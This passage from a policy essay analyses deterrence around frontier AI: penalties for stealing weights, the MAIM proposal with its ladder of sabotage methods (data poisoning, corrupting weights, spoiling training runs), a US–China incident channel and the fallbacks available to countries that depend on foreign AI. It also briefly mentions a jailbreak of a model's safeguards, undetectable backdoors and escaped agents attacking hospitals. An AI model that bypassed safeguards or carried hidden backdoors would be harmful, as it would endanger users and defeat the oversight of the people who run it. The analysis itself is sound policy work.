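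The study mainly names sanctions and diplomatic measures as responses. This weakens the argument that the military forces a country already has can protect its AI, because other countries are unlikely to believe a threat to bomb them for copying a file. Existing forces are more useful for deterring physical attacks on data centres.

The US government can usually trace a major cyber operation, often to a particular group. Proving this in public is harder, which makes it easier for a rival to deny responsibility. Officials therefore need to decide in advance how to respond when the accused state disputes the evidence. Even good evidence may not show who gave the orders. For example, American agencies say China's government probably knew about the distillation, but that doesn't settle whether to punish the companies or the state.

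**Private ownership.** Companies own most frontier AI, and the United States has made no clear commitment about how it would respond if a rival stole or damaged it. By contrast, rivals know that attacking a government missile silo means war. A company may hide a breach to protect its reputation, and the government can't punish a theft it doesn't know about. A promise to retaliate could also make companies spend less on their own security. To avoid this, the government could limit the promise to companies that reach a required security level and report incidents quickly.

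Hostile acts include stealing weights, sabotaging infrastructure, attacking through suppliers and coercing staff. If a government published an exact penalty for each, rivals could choose acts that fell just short of those listed, and the government might have to carry out a threat that no longer made sense. Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed classified policy and a shorter, vaguer public statement. They also warn that naming AI systems as strategic assets could draw attention to their value and their weaknesses.

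A penalty deters a rival only if the rival isn't already suffering it. The FBI blamed North Korea for the October 2026 theft from Binance, but North Korea has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006, so the threat of more sanctions is weak. China has much more trade to lose, but it can also retaliate. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, notes that China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products and weapons, after the United States raised tariffs in 2025.

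### Is stealing a model just espionage?

States have long tolerated much spying because nearly all of them do it. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken personnel records on more than 21 million people, including applicants for security clearances. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect but said American spies would have taken the same opportunity. Governments usually respond to spying by expelling diplomats or charging individual hackers, not by using force.

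Sabotage differs from theft because it damages something the owner is using. Many governments accept that a cyber attack can count as a use of force if its effects resemble those of a bomb. A threat to respond with force is therefore fairly believable when an attack destroys a data centre, but not when it steals model weights.

This is a problem for AI developers, because stolen weights could do more harm than a week without a data centre. The most promising penalty for theft would also make the stolen model less useful. A thief needs chips to run a model, so a country could threaten to cut off the thief's access to chips or rented computing power. But the United States already restricts both. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department moved to further limit China's access to advanced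 chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. These restrictions may slow Chinese AI, but they leave the United States with less to threaten after a theft.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotaging AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower expected that a nuclear attack on the other would lead to its own destruction.

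The argument starts with a state that tries to dominate others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the project succeeds, rivals may be at that state's mercy. If its developers lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it finishes, whichever outcome they think more likely. Since every state can foresee this, none should make the attempt.

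Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how sabotage could escalate, shown here from the mildest step to the most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyber attack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant, deleting code |
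| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They treat stealing weights as equal in seriousness to sabotage and more serious than ordinary spying, which is not how states have usually treated theft.

They argue that MAIM is already the default because sabotage is easier than defence. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees would still be a threat. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because the milder steps should be enough.

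If the argument is right, the threat would also slow the AI race. In an ordinary race, each side speeds up because the other does, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that under mutual deterrence each side slows the other down.

### Would the threat of sabotage hold?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't tell whether its chips are running models for customers or training a dangerous one. Better methods can also produce a more capable model on the same chips, without any new construction for satellites to detect.

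Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging service. States could also demand inspections under threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a project obeys agreed limits, so that no human inspector learns its secrets. They admit that this is speculative. Their claim about spying may well be true of companies still near SL3, but an isolated SL5 network is meant to make such spying very hard.

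Sabotage may also fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists precedents including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and the United States still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Both cases suggest that sabotage delays a determined programme rather than ending it. Deleting code from an AI developer's servers may cause even less delay if the developer can restore a backup from a few hours earlier.

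Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways to attack AI projects, such as poisoning data, corrupting weights or interfering with the software that handles faulty chips. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the victim might blame bad luck. This makes covert sabotage safer for the attacker but a weaker deterrent, because a developer who thinks a run failed by accident will try again.

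Escalation is the most dangerous problem. Iran struck Amazon's data centres during a war that had already begun, but a Chinese missile attack on a data centre in Texas would start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyber attack for the start of a war, and to build data centres far from cities. These measures could reduce misunderstandings and deaths, but they don't give the victim a reason to avoid escalating further than the attacker did.

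It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. The example above lists possible attacks but not the conduct that would justify them. AI capabilities improve gradually, and AI already does some of the leading developers' research, so there may be no obvious moment when ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues say defining these thresholds is one of the "wicked problems" that need continual adjustment rather than a single solution. They would at least separate consumer services from projects that threaten other states.

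No government has publicly confirmed sabotaging a rival's frontier training run, and the threat of sabotage has not visibly slowed American developers. Rivals may not yet see these projects as a threat to their survival, or mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) may not be the default. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Could a country make its AI too secure?

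If MAIM does restrain states, a state with perfect security would no longer be restrained. Its security could also push a frightened rival towards more violent methods. Suppose a rival can choose between doing nothing, covert sabotage and a missile strike. The strike has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project and brings the rival an expected loss of 60, including from retaliation. Sabotage brings a loss of 5 and has a 60 per cent chance of stopping a weakly protected project, but only a 5 per cent chance of stopping a very secure one. The table shows the rival's total expected loss.

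| Rival's choice | If the finished project would cost it 20 | If the finished project would cost it 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 100 |
| Sabotage a weakly protected project | 13 | 45 |
| Sabotage a very secure project | 24 | 100 |
| Launch a missile strike | 62 | 70 |

When the project is weakly protected, the rival's best choice is sabotage, whether it fears only a modest loss or fears for its survival. When the project is very secure, a rival that fears only a modest loss does nothing, as intended, but one that fears for its survival launches the missiles. *Against racing to AGI* similarly warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

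Cold War governments faced a similar problem with missile defence. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay largely vulnerable to each other's missiles, because a shield might have tempted its owner to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar understandings not to fortify AI data centres, but they also want weights kept safe from terrorists. Taken literally, both proposals would be met by something like SL4, which would keep out terrorists but not a top-priority state operation.

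I don't think this is a good enough reason to stop at SL4. An intruder who can spoil a training run can probably also steal the model, and theft is a more familiar danger than a missile strike meant to prevent superintelligence. But a government that builds SL5 facilities should also look for ways to reassure rivals about what happens inside them, perhaps by funding research on inspections as well as construction.

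MAIM also conflicts with the strategy the experts ranked first, because a government can't easily threaten to punish all sabotage of its AI while accepting that rivals may sabotage its most dangerous projects. It could instead threaten to retaliate for theft and for attacks on AI in hospitals, banks and command posts, and stay deliberately vague about how it would respond to sabotage of a superintelligence project.

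### What have the United States and China agreed?

Inspections would need an agreement, and the United States and China are still at a much earlier stage. They met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, including its military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

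In 2026 the presidents took up the subject themselves. The table shows how much of the result is in writing.

| 2026 | What officials announced | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments published short, nearly identical statements |
| 26 September | A memorandum between the two militaries on preventing and handling crises | A promise to conclude one "as soon as possible" |
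| 19 November | AI should always stay under human control | China's account attributes this to Xi |
| 20 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | No published text |

The September statements came after Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the White House writes "SI" where China writes "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, doesn't use it. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on one side's account of an agreement.

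Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that the channel should carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

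The military understanding is even vaguer. Bessent described it on television the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Chinese state news agency's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

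Bessent's wording also varied, from saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" to saying that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second, narrower version would allow an AI system to choose targets for individual drones once a person had started the operation. Even the broader version might not change much, since American officers already approved strikes during the war with Iran, though the pace left them little time for each one. A rival would also find it very hard to check whether a person had made a decision or just pressed a button.

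The incident channel is more promising because both sides benefit from avoiding an accidental conflict. Suppose agents like those that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese hospitals. China might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt warning, with technical details that helped China stop the agents, could prevent that. But a state could abuse the channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident, so the other side would still need its own evidence.

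Such a channel, with a staff of 40 at $350,000 each, would cost $14 million a year, less than four Patriot-type interceptors at the price assumed earlier. It would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a mistaken attack costing $30 billion by about 0.05 percentage points.

The channel between the two countries would also have to work in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learn. Regular test calls between named technical staff would be a good start. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in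 Miami, where they could publish who will answer calls on the channel, which incidents each side must report and how quickly.

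## How should countries that depend on foreign AI choose?

Most countries rent access to frontier models and have no weights of their own to protect, so they don't face the cost of SL5. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. For other countries, losing access to a model may be a bigger risk than theft. The Pentagon also worries about its suppliers, but those suppliers are subject to American law.

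These countries can't match a great power's forces either. An army like Estonia's has to hold out until allies arrive, and the government, banks and power grid have to keep working in the meantime.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

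Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not reliably check nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

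| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain "trusted partners", and Mythos 5 returns to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

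The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In the dispute that followed, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic said it had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Customers therefore got back a slightly less useful model.

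Even a careful customer could hardly have planned for these export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 supported the view that using software remotely isn't an export. A bill to extend the controls to remote access was still before Congress. One customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

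Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis argues instead, in *The Anthropic episode*, that officials apparently wanted the models offline for everyone and used export control because it was the quickest law available. This is a persuasive account of the motive on 12 June, but it fits less well with 26 June, when Mythos 5 went back to American organisations that defend critical infrastructure while Anthropic was still seeking approval for its international partners. An allied hospital loses the same service whatever the motive.

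The government has continued to influence who gets access since then. OpenAI first released its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). It had also asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but reversed that request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The day after that report, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework for access. It was unclear whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

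### What would a cut-off cost?

The June order probably did little direct damage, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A longer and wider cut-off would do far more damage.

Suppose a country gains $10 billion a year from American AI. It could also spend $100 million a year on a domestic fallback system that would preserve 80 per cent of that gain.

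| Event | Loss without a fallback | Amount the fallback saves |
|---|---|---|
| The best model disappears for 18 days, reducing the gain by 10 per cent | $49 million | Nothing, if the other American models are still better |
| All American models disappear for six months | $5 billion | $4 billion |

The fallback is worthwhile if the chance of the six-month cut-off is above 2.5 per cent a year. The June 2026 order is a poor example of the loss a country should insure against, but it is good evidence that the chance isn't zero. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would lobby hard against a long cut-off, but they also had good commercial reasons to oppose the June order, and it went ahead anyway.

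### What does the NATO pledge pay for?

In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. NATO (2025) divides this into "at least 3.5%" for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and "up to 1.5%" for related spending, which includes protecting critical infrastructure and defending networks. The related spending also covers civil preparedness, innovation and the arms industry (LatestLY, *NATO members pledge 5 pc GDP on defence spending by 2035*). Members will review the balance in 2029.

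The division partly protects money for civilian cyber defence, because a finance minister who cuts hospital network security to lower taxes moves the country further from the full 5 per cent. The protection is weak, however, because spending the same money on artillery shells would leave the total unchanged. Taken literally, the pledge sets a minimum for core defence and a maximum for everything else, so a country could meet it by spending the whole 5 per cent on weapons. Network security also has to compete with bridges, ports and pipelines for the 1.5 per cent.

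The wording also makes it easy to relabel existing spending as defence-related. Euronews quotes the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German think tank, warning of "creative accounting". According to Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara*, allies already spend an average of 2.31 per cent of GDP on core defence and 3.76 per cent including related items. Spending on the related items alone is therefore 1.45 per cent, which almost meets the target nine years early.

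The table applies these averages to a country with a GDP of $1 trillion, and ignores economic growth.

| | Target | Spending now | Still to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core defence | $35.0 billion | $23.1 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Related security | $15.0 billion | $14.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $50.0 billion | $37.6 billion | $12.4 billion |

About 96 per cent of the new money would go to core defence. The government could fill the remaining $0.5 billion by relabelling a road repair, which would do nothing to protect computers. Outsiders would struggle to notice because, as the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) points out, NATO's official figures leave out progress on the 1.5 per cent. A government that wants better network security should set its own spending figure for it within the 1.5 per cent and publish what the money bought.

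### How have Britain, Germany and Estonia chosen?

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 puts most of its money into conventional and nuclear forces. The government planned to spend £15 billion on its nuclear warhead programme and £6 billion on munitions during the current parliament. It promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which will use AI to connect sensors and weapons, and a new command for cyber and electronic warfare.

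Most of Britain's spending on AI capacity is outside the defence budget. Woodward and Rogoyski list £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 and £500 million to back British AI companies. But Britain's flagship AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain is buying the ability to run and test models rather than to match the best ones. Its skill at testing also gives it something to offer Washington, which may help it keep access to American AI.

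In March 2025, Germany changed its constitution so that its debt limit no longer applies to combined spending above 1 per cent of GDP on a group of items that includes defence, intelligence, civil protection and computer security. The Star's *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) reports that Germany plans to double its defence spending to over €200 billion by 2030. That is far above the threshold, so any extra spending on computer security is exempt from the limit.

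Cyber defence in Germany therefore no longer has to compete with schools for room under the debt limit, but it still has to compete with tanks, which are also exempt. Ministries also have a new reason to describe ordinary computer upgrades as security. At 3 per cent interest, each €1 billion borrowed costs €30 million a year until Germany repays it.

Estonia borders Russia and has a population of about 1.3 million. ICDS reports that its prime minister said in July 2026 that the country already invests almost 7 per cent of GDP in defence. Estonia has also prepared for the loss of its territory or data centres. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important government databases there, in a "data embassy" with legal protection like an ordinary embassy's. If an invader captured Tallinn, the state would still have its land and population registers. Britain has less need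 of this because an invader is unlikely to occupy London.

### Should a country build its own frontier model?

Building a national frontier model would protect a country most completely against a foreign cut-off, and would train engineers who might otherwise leave. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and cite projections that each frontier model in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion to develop. For the country with the $1 trillion economy, a $4 billion cluster and a $2 billion model would take 40 per cent of a year's related security spending. It would then have to pay for another model as soon as its rivals improved theirs.

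It would still depend on foreign suppliers for chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which found that about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually American. If the country did catch up, its weights would be worth stealing, and it would need something like SL5 to protect them.

Adapting an existing open model to a national language costs only a few million dollars and is a much better use of a small budget.

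### Can open-weight models fill the gap?

No foreign government can switch off a model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own computers. Running a model this way is the best protection most countries can afford. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that secure domestic facilities for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

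Having the chips to run a model matters as much as being able to download it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Those chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the price per chip implied by the cluster estimate above, so a facility with $200 million of chips could run roughly 60 to 100 copies. That might be enough for ministries and power companies, but not for a whole economy. K3 was also much worse at cyber attack than the best American models, so it would probably be a weaker tool for finding a network's flaws before an enemy does.

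Running a Chinese open model domestically keeps the data in the country, which removes the most obvious worry about a Chinese online service. But the weights could still contain a backdoor, and the poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find the backdoor. No public evidence shows that a leading Chinese developer has planted one.

Carelessness may be a more immediate problem. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants allies to buy American AI, and the models it tested are now old, so a country should repeat the test on whichever model it plans to use.

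A country's choice should depend on its likely enemies. Taiwan should keep Chinese models out of its command posts. A Portuguese tax office could reasonably use one to summarise public documents, provided the model can't send email or change records.

Countries could also lose access to new open models. China could stop releasing them, and in July 2026 reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open models led Microsoft, Nvidia and others to defend open weights publicly. CEPA, a US think tank, argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of open-source AI, which is true of copies that people already have. A government should therefore store the weights it needs while they are available, and buy the chips to run them, instead of relying on a foreign hosting service.

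### Would more suppliers or shared computing help?

A country that contracts with several AI suppliers spends little extra beyond the staff time needed to test their systems, and is well protected against ordinary failures, which rarely affect all suppliers at once. But if there were a 2 per cent chance each year that the US government would stop every American supplier from serving the country, and it used no others, it would face at least a 2 per cent chance each year of losing all its AI services. Adding another American supplier wouldn't lower that minimum.

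Buying Anthropic's models through a different cloud company didn't help in June, because the order applied to Anthropic on every platform. A contract clause promising 90 days' notice wouldn't have helped either, since a supplier can't overrule its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. For most NATO members, a Chinese online service would be a poor second supplier for sensitive work, so they have to rely mainly on the open-weight model.

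Allies can also pool their computing. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, more than most of its members could afford alone. How much pooling saves depends on whether the members need the chips at the same time. Suppose five countries each need 1,000 chips on a normal day and 3,000 in an emergency. Separately, they would have to buy 15,000. If their emergencies never overlap, a shared pool of 7,000 is enough. But an American cut-off would be an emergency for all five at once, and they would need 15,000 again.

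Pooling therefore protects well against a fire or missile strike in one country, but less well against the loss of American models. It still lets small states share engineers and testers, who are often harder to find than chips. Members should agree in advance on who gets priority, because the host country could be tempted to serve its own ministries first.

**Promises of access.** Woodward and Rogoyski also want allies to negotiate published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, and exemptions for friendly countries. Such an agreement would cost almost nothing, and allies have some leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the leading maker of machines that print advanced chips. But Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it could not be sure of GPS in a crisis. An American promise on AI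 is likewise worth having, but allies should still keep their fallback.

### Fitting the choice to the country

Suppose a country spends $200 million on a facility for open models, $30 million on a year of testing and $5 million on adapting a model to its language. The total of $235 million would buy about 59 Patriot-type interceptors at the price assumed earlier.

| | $1 trillion economy | Estonia, with a GDP of roughly $45 billion |
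|---|---|---|
| One year of related spending at 1.5 per cent | $15 billion | $675 million |
| Share that the package would take | 1.6% | 35% |

The larger country should buy the package. It would use about half of the $0.5 billion the government still has to find in the related category, so the government could pay for it without cancelling any weapons. Estonia would do better to rent part of a shared facility further west, as it did with its databases, and keep a few small machines at home for work that can't wait for an international connection. It should not buy the whole package alone, because its forces need the interceptors and a facility in Tallinn would be within range of Russian missiles.

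Both countries should fix their ordinary networks first. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a pound spent on the basic security of critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. Patches and spare equipment also keep working whatever the US or Chinese government decides.

Governments can find out how much they depend on foreign AI without spending much. Bego (2026), in a Chatham House paper on how military spending could change the AI race, recommends that companies run "tech decoupling" stress tests, which model a sudden loss of foreign technology. A ministry could go further and block its American models for a working day, after warning staff and exempting emergency services. If the block only slows down translation, the ministry can probably spend its money on something other than a fallback. If benefit payments stop, it needs a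 fallback more urgently than a better model.
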